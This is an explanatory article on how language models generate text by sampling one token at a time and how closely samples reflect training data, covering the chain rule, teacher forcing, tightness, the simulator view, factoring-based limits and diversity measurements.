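# How language models generate text by sampling, and how far the samples reflect their training data and their knowledge

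## How does a language model write a text one token at a time?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening words of a document, it computes how probable each possible next word is. Engineers use language models to score existing text and to produce new text. To produce text, a small separate routine picks one of the possible next words at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. The model then repeats the computation on the longer text. The idea of modelling a language by predicting its next symbol goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948, and most chatbots still produce their answers this way.

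This procedure is called autoregressive sampling, or free-running generation. Researchers want to know how closely the resulting texts resemble the human writing the model learned from, and how much of what the model has learned ever appears in them. Making much progress on either question requires knowing precisely which distribution the texts come from, and that takes a little probability theory.

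### Tokens, scores and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each usually a word or a piece of one. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026). Word fragments are a compromise between whole words and single characters, both of which Graves (2013) tried in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*. A vocabulary of whole words often exceeds 100,000 entries and still leaves out web addresses and long numbers. The character-level network needed only 49 symbols for a corpus of newspaper text and could invent new words. It predicted slightly worse than the word-level one, but extra regularisation narrowed the gap. Every vocabulary also contains an end token, which marks the end of the text.

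To get from a text to a prediction, a neural network (in current models nearly always a transformer) condenses the tokens so far into one vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length. The inner product of the two vectors is that token's score, or logit, and a function called the softmax turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

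Scores can be any real numbers. Exponentiating them makes them positive, and dividing each result by the total makes them sum to 1. With two candidates whose scores are 0.405 and 0, the exponentials are 1.5 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. Because an exponential is never zero, every token in the vocabulary gets some probability in every context, even if it would make no sense there.

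The network outputs the next-token distribution, which is the full list of probabilities for the next token. Selecting one token from that list is a separate decision, so Aboulalaâ rightly objects to the common description of a language model as predicting "the next best word".

Multiplying next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole document. This is the chain rule:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots p(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})\;p(\text{end}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

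The last factor is easy to forget, but *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) includes it explicitly. Without it, the product is the probability that a text begins with these tokens, which is usually much larger than the probability that the text consists of exactly these tokens.

The chain rule holds without approximation for any distribution over texts, including whatever distribution lies behind human writing, so a good enough next-token predictor could in principle reproduce that distribution exactly. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this arguably the most tempting defence of next-token prediction. They add that it concerns only what such a predictor can express and leaves open whether training ever produces that predictor.

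### The loop

Generation starts from a prefix, which may be a user's prompt or empty. The network computes the next-token distribution for that prefix. The sampler then chooses a token using a random number generated outside the network, uniformly between 0 and 1. If a line of length 1 is divided into one piece per token, each as long as its token's probability, the next token is the one whose piece contains that number. Software for graphics processors often uses an equivalent method, the Gumbel-max trick, which adds independent Gumbel noise to every token's score and picks the token with the largest result. This gives exactly the same probabilities without the sorting and summing. The sampler adds the new token to the prefix and the network runs again, until the sampler draws the end token.

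The network is deterministic, and the randomness comes from picking samples, as Graves noted in 2013. If the prompt and the random numbers stay the same, so does the text, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. With different random numbers, the same network produces a different text, even though it assigns the same probabilities to every continuation. Because the sampler draws each output from the distribution the network computes, one output is evidence about a model in roughly the way that one throw is evidence about a die.

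The sampler may also reshape the distribution through temperature or truncation before it draws a token. Plain sampling, which leaves the distribution unchanged, has the older name ancestral sampling because the sampler draws each token only after its "ancestors" in the chain rule. The chance that the loop starts with $x_1$ is $p(x_1)$, and the chance that it then continues with $x_2$ is $p(x_2 \mid x_1)$. The chance that it produces a particular document is the product of all these factors, which is exactly the probability that the chain rule assigns to that document. Unlike altered sampling, plain sampling therefore produces whole documents with the right probabilities, even though it draws only one token at a time.

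The sampler passes only the drawn token to the next step. It discards the random number and the other candidate tokens, and the next input doesn't record whether the drawn token had a probability of 0.9 or 0.0001. The network receives the drawn token in the same form as a token that a person typed.

### A worked example: sun and rain

Take a toy model of very short weather reports. The first token is "sun" with probability 0.6 or "rain" with probability 0.4. After "sun" the text ends (0.5) or adds "again" (0.5). After "rain" it ends (0.9) or adds "again" (0.1). After "again" it always ends. (A softmax could only approximate that last certainty.) The model can produce four documents:

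| Document | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| sun | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
| sun again | 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.30 |
| rain | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| rain again | 0.4 × 0.1 × 1 | 0.04 |

Suppose the random numbers are 0.37 and 0.81. On the first line, "sun" covers 0 to 0.6, so 0.37 gives "sun". On the second line, ending the text covers 0 to 0.5 and "again" covers 0.5 to 1, so 0.81 gives "again", and the document is "sun again". If the first number had been 0.72, the first token would have been "rain". The same 0.81 would then have ended the text, because after "rain", ending the text covers 0 to 0.9.

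The most probable document is "rain", even though "sun" is the most probable first token. The 0.60 probability of "sun" is split evenly between two documents, while nearly all of the 0.40 probability of "rain" goes to one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of sampling, so it starts with "sun" and ends up with a document of probability 0.30, whichever way it breaks the tie. Beam search extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. Here it would find "rain" by keeping just two. With a real vocabulary and texts of several hundred tokens, there are far too many candidates to check, and beam search can also miss the most probable one.

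Over many runs, plain sampling produces "rain" 36% of the time and "rain again" 4% of the time. It does not search for the most likely document.

### Teacher forcing

During training, the program feeds the network a real text and samples no tokens. At each position, the network computes a next-token distribution from the true tokens before that position. The program looks up the probability of the token that actually came next and adjusts the network's parameters to raise it. This method is called teacher forcing, and researchers usually trace it to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a French sentence. The inputs are a start marker, "Ils", "regardent" and a full stop. The target at each position is the next token, so the targets are "Ils", "regardent", the full stop and an end marker. The input after "Ils" is "regardent"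 even if the network gave "regardent" a probability of one in a million.

A network can also train in free-running mode, taking its own predictions as input. *Flipped Classroom* (2022), a paper on forecasting time series, explains that this is slow because early predictions are poor and each becomes the input to the next, so errors accumulate when the network has barely begun to learn. Teacher forcing avoids this problem but leaves a mismatch between training and use that researchers call exposure bias.

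Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that debates about next-token prediction conflate the two modes. They also show that teacher forcing can itself fail, before any sampling. Their test case is a graph in which several paths lead out from a start node and only one reaches a given goal. The network receives the list of connections, the start and the goal, and has to write out the right path. Only the first step is hard. Tracing the path backwards from the goal would reveal it, since only one path leads there.

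Under teacher forcing, however, the network is given the earlier nodes of the correct answer as it learns to predict the later ones. It can predict nearly every later node by looking up which connection leaves the previous node, without using the goal. Because this shortcut works for almost all of the answer, the first step gets too little training signal and the network doesn't learn it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. A transformer and Mamba, a network of a different design, both failed the task completely on the same kind of graphs they had trained on.

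They built the task to bring this out, and they only conjecture that story-writing has a similar structure. Still, the result shows that high average accuracy can be misleading, because a model can predict nearly every token of a text well and still do very badly at the one token that decides the rest. In some settings, training the network to predict several future tokens at once, without showing it the earlier part of the answer, removed the failure.

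### Log loss, entropy and KL divergence

Training lowers the log loss. The log loss on a single token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and the log loss on a body of text is the average over all its tokens. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits. If "rain again" is a training text, the toy model's loss is 1.32 bits on "rain", 3.32 bits on "again" and zero on the ending, for a total of 4.64 bits. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) points out that the loss on an observed word grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero, so training strongly pushes the model to keep a little probability on every word.

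Papers often report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per word. One of Graves's word-level networks reached a perplexity of 126 on newspaper text, meaning its predictions were on average as uncertain as an even choice among 126 words.

Entropy is the same average negative log probability, calculated on draws from the distribution itself instead of on outside text. It measures how spread out the distribution is. Four equally likely documents have an entropy of 2 bits, while the toy model, which rarely produces "rain again", has an entropy of 1.76 bits per document.

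Now suppose that the weather reports come from a real diary in which all four documents are equally common. The diary's entropy is 2 bits, and no predictor can average a lower loss than that on its text. The toy model's log loss on the diary is 2.40 bits per document, nearly half of it due to "rain again", which makes up a quarter of the diary and to which the model gives only 0.04. The excess of 0.40 bits is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from using one distribution $Q$ to predict text drawn from another distribution $P$:

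$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = \underbrace{-\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x)}_{\text{log loss of } Q \text{ on text from } P} - \underbrace{\Big(-\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)\Big)}_{\text{entropy of } P}$$

The model doesn't affect the entropy of the source, so lowering the log loss is equivalent to lowering the KL divergence. In practice, the source is a finite collection of texts that stands in for the language as a whole. The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Using the diary's probabilities to predict the toy model's text takes only 0.24 extra bits. Training uses the direction that gives a large penalty when the model assigns too little probability to text that occurs, and a smaller penalty when it assigns probability to text that doesn't.

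The toy model's entropy (1.76 bits) and its log loss on the diary (2.40 bits) also differ, which the definitions allow. On average, the model assigns higher probability to its own documents than to the diary's.

### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is a model that has only learned to predict text. Given a question, it continues the kind of document the question might appear in, so it may write an answer or, if the text looks like an exam paper, another question. Before the public uses a model, developers usually train it further using demonstrations of good answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for things like correct solutions. The result is called a post-trained model.

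Post-training changes the model's probabilities but not the generation loop. The conversation so far is the prefix, the reply is the continuation, and the end token closes the reply. However, training no longer aims only to match existing text. Log loss on human writing is the natural measure of a base model, because training minimised it. A post-trained model can have a higher log loss and still do what its developers wanted.

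### When does a text end?

The loop stops when the sampler draws the end token, but the chain rule alone does not guarantee that this will ever happen. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. Every text starts with "a". Each "a" is followed by another "a" (with probability 0.7), a "b" (0.2) or the end token (0.1), and each "b" is always followed by another "b". Every next-token distribution sums to one, yet the finite texts have a total probability of only one third. The other two thirds belongs to texts that never end. A model is called tight if the probability of generating a text that never ends is zero.

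A positive chance of stopping at every step is not enough for tightness. In another of their examples, the end token has probability $1/(e^t+1)$ after $t$ tokens, which is 0.5 at the start, then 0.27, 0.12, 0.05 and so on. A text that gets past the first few steps will probably run forever, and the finite texts have a total probability of about 0.70. If the chance of stopping instead falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, every text ends with probability 1. Unless an ending is certain at some step, a model is tight exactly when its stopping probabilities, each averaged over all texts still running at that step, add up to infinity. Even in a tight model, the average length of a text can be infinite, as it is in the 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 case.

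For transformers of fixed depth, Du and colleagues prove that no probability leaks to texts that never end. However long the text gets, the network's context vector stays within a bounded region, so the softmax always gives the end token at least some fixed, though possibly tiny, probability. The proof depends on the softmax never giving a probability of zero, so it doesn't cover truncation, which sets some probabilities to zero.

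Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) show in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that a decoding rule that considers only the top-ranked tokens may exclude the end token at every step. The text then never ends, even if the model is tight, meaning that plain sampling from it ends with probability 1. In their tests on small recurrent networks, plain sampling always finished within 1,500 tokens, while greedy decoding failed to finish in about 12% of cases with one type of network and 1.5% with another. With a small version of GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, greedy decoding reached a 500-token limit without finishing in 38% of cases. Some of those texts might have ended soon after the limit, and the model is old, so the figure is poor evidence of how often current systems would fail to stop. Welleck and colleagues' simplest remedy is to keep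 the end token among the candidates at every step.

Deployed systems usually stop generating at the end token or at a maximum length, whichever comes first (*Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens*, 2024). With a limit of one token, the weather model outputs "sun" 60% of the time, which includes both the complete document "sun" and the opening of "sun again". A text that reaches the limit is therefore a sample from the model's distribution over openings, and anyone who compares the lengths or endings of samples with those of human documents has to count such texts separately.

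## What would the samples look like if the model had learned its training data perfectly?

If a model's next-token distributions were exactly right, plain sampling would produce every document as often as the source of the training text does.

To prove this, write $P$ for the source and $Q$ for the model. Assume that after every opening that can occur in a real document, $P$ and $Q$ give the same probability to every next token, including the end token. The chance of sampling a particular document is the product of the model's next-token probabilities. Each factor equals the corresponding factor for the source, and the chain rule turns the product of those back into the source's probability for the whole document:

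$$Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n+1}Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\prod_{t=1}^{n+1}P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=P(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and $x_{n+1}$ is the end token. If the source can never produce a document, some token in it has probability zero after an opening that the source can produce. The model also gives that token probability zero after the same opening, so the sampler never produces the document either.

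The same argument applies when the model starts from a prompt, so it would produce each continuation as often as that continuation follows the prompt in the source. Exposure bias would do no harm, because the prefixes the model generates would have the same distribution as the human-written prefixes it trained on.

Real models fall short of perfect learning by amounts that researchers can measure. Pinsker's inequality uses a model's extra log loss (its KL divergence from the source) to limit how far its probabilities can be from the source's. If the extra loss is 0.01 bits per document, the probabilities that the model and the source give to any set of documents differ by at most 6 percentage points. But an extra loss of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 10 bits over a thousand-token document, which is too large for the inequality to guarantee anything.

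### A perfect model need not copy

A model could also match the training set, giving probability only to the documents in it. Plain sampling would then pick a training document at random and reproduce it word for word. As Aboulalaâ points out, any new text has probability zero under that distribution. Aboulalaâ defines the source, by contrast, as the distribution of a passage drawn at random from all the text produced in a language, and treats the training set as a finite sample from it.

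In the weather diary, "sun", "sun again", "rain" and "rain again" are equally common. If someone copies ten entries at random, there is a 5.6% chance that none of them reads "rain again". In that case, a model that matched the ten entries exactly would never write "rain again", while a model that matched the whole diary would write it a quarter of the time.

With real text, the training set covers far less of what is possible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{470}$ different texts of a hundred tokens, and any collection contains only a tiny fraction of them. A network can still give sensible probabilities to texts that were not in its training data, because it maps contexts with similar continuations to nearby vectors, so what it learns from one context carries over to others.

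A perfect model of the source would still sometimes copy text. If one document in ten thousand is a standard software licence, one sample in ten thousand would be too.

"The source" also depends on how developers prepare the text. They choose which collections to include and how heavily to weight them. Aboulalaâ describes how a training program joins articles into one long stream and cuts it into blocks of, say, 4,096 tokens, so a block may start in the middle of an article. A perfect model would reproduce the proportions of the prepared text, which may differ a good deal from the proportions of what people believe or publish.

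### Errors appear in proportion

A model that matched its training data exactly would also reproduce the mistakes in it. If 3% of the documents with a certain opening misspell a name, 3% of the samples with that opening will misspell it too. Hoaxes, outdated figures and opinions that few people hold would also appear as often as they do in the training data. As Aboulalaâ puts it, high probability means that a text is typical, and a typical text can be wrong.

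Suppose 80% of the documents on some subject give the right date for an event and 20% give a wrong one. A single sample from a model that had learned this data perfectly would have a 20% chance of giving a wrong date, and ten samples would have an 89% chance of including at least one. This wouldn't be a malfunction, because the model generates plausible documents on the subject, and some of those contain a wrong date.

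Drawing many samples and counting the dates would reveal the right one, since it would outnumber wrong dates by about four to one. But this works only because most of the documents are right. If 60% of them gave the wrong date, a perfect model would give it 60% of the time, and the most common answer would be wrong. The model's probabilities would still be calibrated, in the sense that they match observed frequencies. Aboulalaâ stresses that these probabilities are for which token comes next, and that calibration about tokens implies nothing about whether a statement is true.

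A model trained on a finite set can also make errors that the source doesn't contain. Some facts, such as a stranger's date of birth, follow no pattern that a network could use to infer them. Aboulalaâ cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated model must produce false statements at a rate roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text.

### Each token is evidence about who is writing

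Every document comes from some author in some situation, and the text only gradually reveals which. Let $s$ stand for the situation. The source's next-token distribution is then a weighted average:

$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_s P(s\mid x_{<t})\;P(x_t\mid x_{<t},s)$$

The first factor is the probability of situation $s$, given the text so far. The second is the probability that an author in that situation would write this token next. After each new token, Bayes' rule multiplies each situation's probability by the probability that an author in that situation would have written the token, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A perfect model has to produce the same averages, however it calculates them.

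To see the size of the effect, suppose that the 20% of documents with the wrong date are all legends, and that the words "Legend says" open half of the legends and 5% of the other documents. Out of a thousand documents:

| Opening | Legends (wrong date) | Others (right date) | Chance of the wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| "Legend says" | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| Anything else | 100 | 760 | 12% |

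The two words raise the chance of the wrong date from 20% to 71% only because they make it more likely that the document is a legend. Later words can reverse the shift. If "but the records" comes next in 2 of those 100 legends and 12 of those 40 other documents, the chance of the wrong date drops to 2 in 14, or 14%.

The model does the same calculation whether a user typed "Legend says" or the sampler drew it. Even when a random number chose the words, the model computes the rest of the text as if they were evidence about an author. The totals still come out right. About 14% of unprompted samples open with "Legend says", and 71% of those give the wrong date, compared with 12% of the other samples, so the overall share of wrong dates is still 20%.

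A human author knows before writing the first word whether the text will be a legend, whereas in plain sampling this is decided along the way, as each token is drawn. Once the sampler has drawn the wrong date, only legends remain possible, so the rest of the sample continues as a legend. The finished documents have the same distribution whether this is decided before the first word or during sampling.

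The formula holds however one sorts the documents, whether by author, genre or decade, so it can't show that a network represents authors or any other category one might sort by.

### Language models as simulators

*Simulators* (Janus, 2022) builds a general account of base models on this kind of picture. Janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI alignment, proposed calling a network trained on prediction a simulator, and the characters and scenes in its output simulacra. Janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which have no goals, although some things that obey them, such as animals, do. When a student fails a test, we attribute the failure to the student, not to the laws of physics. Janus likewise attributes a wrong answer in a sample to one simulated test-taker, and expects that another prompt may produce one who answers correctly.

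If a model predicted its training data perfectly, it follows mathematically that sampling from it one token at a time would reproduce the characters in that data as often as they appear there. Better prediction doesn't necessarily make those characters more capable, so a perfect model's version of a beginner's chess commentary would include a beginner's blunders.

Janus also expects a network to learn something like general laws from its training text, and so to be able to continue situations that appear nowhere in it. The exactness proof doesn't support this, because its assumptions don't cover openings that the source never produces. Janus concedes that many different laws might fit the same training text and diverge outside it. Janus also treats the network as indifferent to what happens in the text it generates, on the stated assumption that training has produced a pure predictor with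 no aims of its own.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed a more cautious version in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. Their main illustration is a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot has supposedly thought of an object. The chatbot generates each answer to fit the previous ones, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player has it regenerate that last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, which couldn't happen if it had settled on one at the start. On the mixture view, the answers had left several objects possible, and the last draw picked one of them.

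Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot as maintaining a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. If a network finished training before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, a chatbot built on it may name France as the champions. Shanahan and colleagues interpret this reply as a faithful portrayal of a well-informed person speaking in 2018. They think there is no "true authentic voice" behind the characters, but they take no position on whether the network represents those characters internally. They offer role-play as a vocabulary for describing behaviour.

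The sharpest criticism of the essay *Simulators* concerns the word "simulator". One commenter calls the core thesis wrong, objecting that many of the essay's sentences make sense only if the network moves a simulated world forward through time. The network is trained only to predict well, and it might do so in some other way. The commenter draws on a later essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. He suggests that the internet probably contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list could pick the primes and multiply them, but a network predicting it from left to right would have to factor every product.

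Another commenter replies that networks are predictors and probably don't run a simulation step by step, but that it is still important to distinguish the assistant character from the network that generates it. The objection doesn't undermine that distinction, which depends on little more than the mixture formula. Claims about what happens inside the network need separate evidence. The simulator reading also fits base models better than post-trained ones. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that post-trained models respond differently to their own text than to other text.

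### Some texts are easy to write but hard to sample token by token

Yudkowsky's list of primes also points to a limit on the exactness result. The proof assumes that the model has the right next-token distributions and ignores how much computation they require. In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) emphasise that the chain rule gives no information about this amount, which can be enormous even when whole documents take little computation to produce.

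Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove this for documents that state a number and then its two prime factors, which are random primes of a fixed length. A program that can work in any order can produce such documents quickly, even for primes with hundreds of digits. It draws random numbers and tests them until it has two primes, multiplies them, and writes out the document.

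Plain sampling has to write the product before its factors. If the product is 8633, a model can try one divisor after another until it finds 89 × 97. But no one knows a fast way to factor products with many hundreds of digits on ordinary computers, and much of cryptography depends on there being none. Suppose a fast model had the right next-token distributions. If someone typed "The prime factors of", then a number of this kind, then "are", the model would have to continue with the factors, because the source allows no other continuation. The model would then be a fast factoring program, so if factoring is hard, no fast model has the right distributions.

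Cao and Vempala assume that any fast program factors at most 1% of such products once the primes are long enough. They conclude that the documents generated by any fast autoregressive model then differ from the source by a statistical distance of at least 0.99, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. A model could generate only numbers that it can factor, but its choice of numbers would then be very different from the source's.

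The difficulty comes from the order of the text. The writer picks two primes at random but first writes their product, which conceals them. Even if a network somehow worked from two particular primes while computing the product's digits, the sampler would pass on only the digits.

Writing the primes before their product solves the problem. In "89 × 97 = 8633", the model draws the two primes digit by digit and then multiplies them. Arnon and colleagues credit the factoring example to earlier work by Wu and extend it to every one-way function, which is a function that is easy to compute but hard to undo. A model writing from left to right can easily produce the input and then the result, but the opposite order is hard. A model that can insert tokens anywhere in its text could also write the factors first and then insert the product in front of them.

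Hidden memory can help too. Arnon and colleagues show that a sampler which privately passes $k$ bits from each step to the next can be replaced by one without memory, though the computation needed grows roughly as $2^k$. A few bits of memory therefore add little, but enough bits to store two long primes may make an otherwise infeasible task feasible. Shanahan and colleagues mention a practical equivalent for twenty questions, in which the chatbot first records its object in a monologue that the player doesn't see. A model that wrote the primes in such a monologue could start its visible reply with their product, then give the primes without having to factor it.

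More training data would not remove the limit, because Arnon and colleagues show that it remains even when the designer of the sampler knows the target distribution completely. Generating the text in a different order does not always help either. A long string of random-looking digits that a program computes from a short secret seed is hard to sample in any fixed order, unless the sampler can store the seed. These proofs concern problems of cryptographic difficulty and do not show how much ordinary writing has the same structure. An exam question that a teacher builds backwards from its answer is at least a mild example.

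Cao and Vempala's main theorem concerns recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory. It assumes that training finds the lowest log loss possible for a given network size. Under that assumption, trying just two sizes has at least a 90% chance of finding a model good enough that, given real openings, no checking program below a chosen size can reliably tell its next $k$ tokens from the source's. The required network size grows only moderately with $k$, but the bound on the network's computing time grows exponentially. That bound leaves ample time to factor a short number by trial and error. For numbers of several hundred digits, it allows more time than any computer could ever use.

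## How closely do real samples match the training text?

In Cao and Vempala's theorem, the test of a model is whether any checking program below a certain size can distinguish its text from the source's. Nobody can run all those programs on a real model, so researchers choose a handful of measurements, apply them to large sets of model samples and human texts, and compare the results.

Comparisons use sets of texts because no one can list the full distribution of either the model or the source. Anyone with access to a model can compute the probability it gives a particular text, but the source's probabilities are unknown. Log loss can therefore score human text with the model but not the model's text with the source, so it can miss bad samples. Suppose a model behaved exactly like the source 95% of the time and wrote gibberish the rest of the time. It would give every real document at least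 95% of the probability the source does, so its extra log loss would be at most 0.074 bits per document. Despite this tiny difference, one sample in twenty would be gibberish, and someone would have to look at the samples to notice.

### Word frequencies, lengths and vocabulary

The oldest measurements come from linguistics. Under Zipf's law, the $k$-th most common word in a large body of text has a frequency roughly proportional to $k^{-s}$, with $s$ close to 1, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Under Heaps' law, the number of different words in a document of length $l$ is roughly proportional to $l^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ below 1. If $\beta$ were 0.5, a document four times as long would have twice as many different words. Document length and the share of punctuation follow no established law, but researchers can still compare them between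 samples and human text.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is a common way to compare a property like length between samples and human text. It is the largest difference, across all possible lengths, between the share of samples and the share of human texts that are no longer than a given length. If 40% of human articles but 55% of samples have at most 100 words, and no other length gives a bigger difference, the distance is 0.15. To test whether chance could explain this distance, one can pool the two sets, split the pool at random many times, and count how often a random split gives at least as large a distance.

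Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, trained networks on English Wikipedia and compared a million samples from each setting with a million held-out human texts. They warn that with sets this large even trivial differences pass a significance test, so the size of a distance matters more than whether it is significant. They generated text by plain sampling, by nucleus (top-p) sampling, and by a randomised form of beam search that kept five partial texts at a time. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share.

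The networks learned only some of the regularities. Where linguists have proposed a formula, the samples matched the Wikipedia figures much more closely than they matched the formula. The fit depended heavily on the network's design and the sampling method. Nucleus sampling matched the growth of vocabulary with text length better than plain sampling did. This may be because training leaves a little probability on every word, so plain sampling sometimes picks words that don't belong. If so, the mismatch is in the model's own distribution, and nucleus sampling hides it.

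An older recurrent design, the LSTM, reproduced the distributions of length, common function words and symbols well, even though its perplexity was 49, against 24 for the best transformer in the study. A model can be much worse at predicting the next word and still get these totals right, because they don't depend on word order. Shuffling the words within every Wikipedia article would produce nonsense with exactly the right word frequencies, lengths and vocabulary sizes. So a match on one of these measurements is very weak evidence that samples resemble human text, although a mismatch does show that they differ.

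These networks had between 59 and 315 million parameters, and the specific results are of mostly historical interest now. The method is still useful.

### Rare sequences

The true probabilities of real texts are unknown, so it is hard to tell which texts a model gives too little probability. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* by using artificial languages. They sampled text from generative models already trained on real text, then trained new networks on those samples. Because the original models defined the true probabilities, the researchers could compare the new network's probability for any sequence with the true one.

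The new networks, both LSTMs and transformers, systematically gave the source's sequences too little probability. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, because any imperfect model has a positive KL divergence from the source and so gives the source's texts too little probability on average. But the shortfall was also worse for rarer sequences. This affects a large part of the distribution, because much of human language consists of sequences that are individually very rare.

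The networks LeBrun and colleagues tested gave rare sequences too little probability, so they had to give other sequences too much. When the researchers damaged well-formed sequences, the networks tended to give the damaged versions too much probability. More training data reduced the underrating of rare sequences but did not remove it.

### How many different continuations?

Samples can also be compared with human text by how varied they are. A simple measure is Distinct-2, the number of different two-token sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of two-token sequences. Another, Self-BLEU, measures how much the texts in a set overlap with each other. Both compare only wording, so they count two paraphrases as different and score a random string of words as highly varied. MAUVE, a popular score from 2021, takes meaning into account. It uses a neural network to turn each text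 into an embedding, a vector that is similar for texts with similar content. It then groups the vectors into clusters and compares how human and generated texts are distributed across them.

None of these measures isolates the variety that remains once the opening of the text is fixed. That variety is hard to measure because a training set usually contains only one continuation per opening. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, therefore pool many openings. For ordinary entropy, the uncertainty about a continuation given its opening equals the entropy of opening–continuation pairs minus the entropy of the openings alone. Researchers can estimate both terms from the pairs, even if no opening appears twice.

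Plain counting would still fail, because almost every pair in a large sample is unique. Wu and Farnia therefore count similar texts as partly the same:

1. They embed all the prefixes and all the continuations, and give any two prefixes a similarity between 0 and 1, and likewise any two continuations.
2. They multiply the two similarities, so that two pairs count as alike only if both their prefixes and their continuations are alike.
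3. They arrange the similarities of $n$ pairs in an $n \times n$ table and divide it by $n$. The eigenvalues of this table (numbers that summarise how many independent directions it contains) are never negative and sum to 1, so they can take the place of probabilities in the entropy formula.
4. They do the same for the prefixes alone, subtract that entropy from the first, and exponentiate the result.

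The outcome is a ratio of two effective numbers:

$$\text{effective continuations}=\frac{\text{effective number of pairs}}{\text{effective number of prefixes}}$$

In a set of four pairs where two share one prefix and two share a completely different one, the effective number of prefixes is 2. If all four continuations are completely different, there are 4 effective pairs and the score is 2. If pairs with the same prefix also have the same continuation, there are only 2 effective pairs and the score is 1.

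Wu and Farnia applied this to three models whose training data is public: OLMo with 1 billion parameters, Pythia with 1 billion and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion. They used prefixes of 3 to 5 tokens and continuations of 2 to 4. The model continued the same prefixes as the training text did. These are the scores for 20,000 pairs with three-token prefixes and two-token continuations:

| Source of the continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
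|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Plain sampling | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Nucleus sampling (top-p 0.9) | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Greedy decoding | 219 | 176 | 179 |

Greedy decoding scores low, as expected, because it always gives the same continuation for the same prefix. Only plain sampling tests the model itself, and its score is 12% below the training data for OLMo and about 8% below for the other two. Repeated evaluations varied by less than about 1 point. Larger models were no better, with shortfalls of 12% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and 10% for a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia.

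A simple word count gives the same ranking and is easier to interpret. Wu and Farnia looked for country names in 20,000 OLMo continuations. The training text named 95 countries, with a spread equivalent to 54 equally common ones. Text from plain sampling named 83, equivalent to 42. Text from greedy decoding named 82, equivalent to 27. The United Kingdom and the United States accounted for 40% of country mentions under greedy decoding, compared with 13% in the training text. The ranking was the same for sports and occupations.

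### What two-token continuations can show

Errors have little chance to accumulate in a two-token continuation, because the model draws the first token straight after human text and the second after only one token of its own. If samples are already too uniform at that length, the cause must lie mostly in the model's next-token distributions.

The shortfall is much less solid than the main table suggests, however. These are the figures for OLMo under plain sampling, worked out from Wu and Farnia's scores at other lengths:

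| | 2-token continuation | 3-token | 4-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-token prefix | 12.2% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 4-token prefix | 7.4% | 3.2% | 0.5% |

The gap has almost vanished at four tokens of each. For Pythia and GPT-Neo, it is still 2.2% and 3.4% at that length. Wu and Farnia correctly report that the gap remains positive at every length, but they use an average that includes greedy decoding, which has by far the largest gap and gives little evidence of whether the model's distribution is right.

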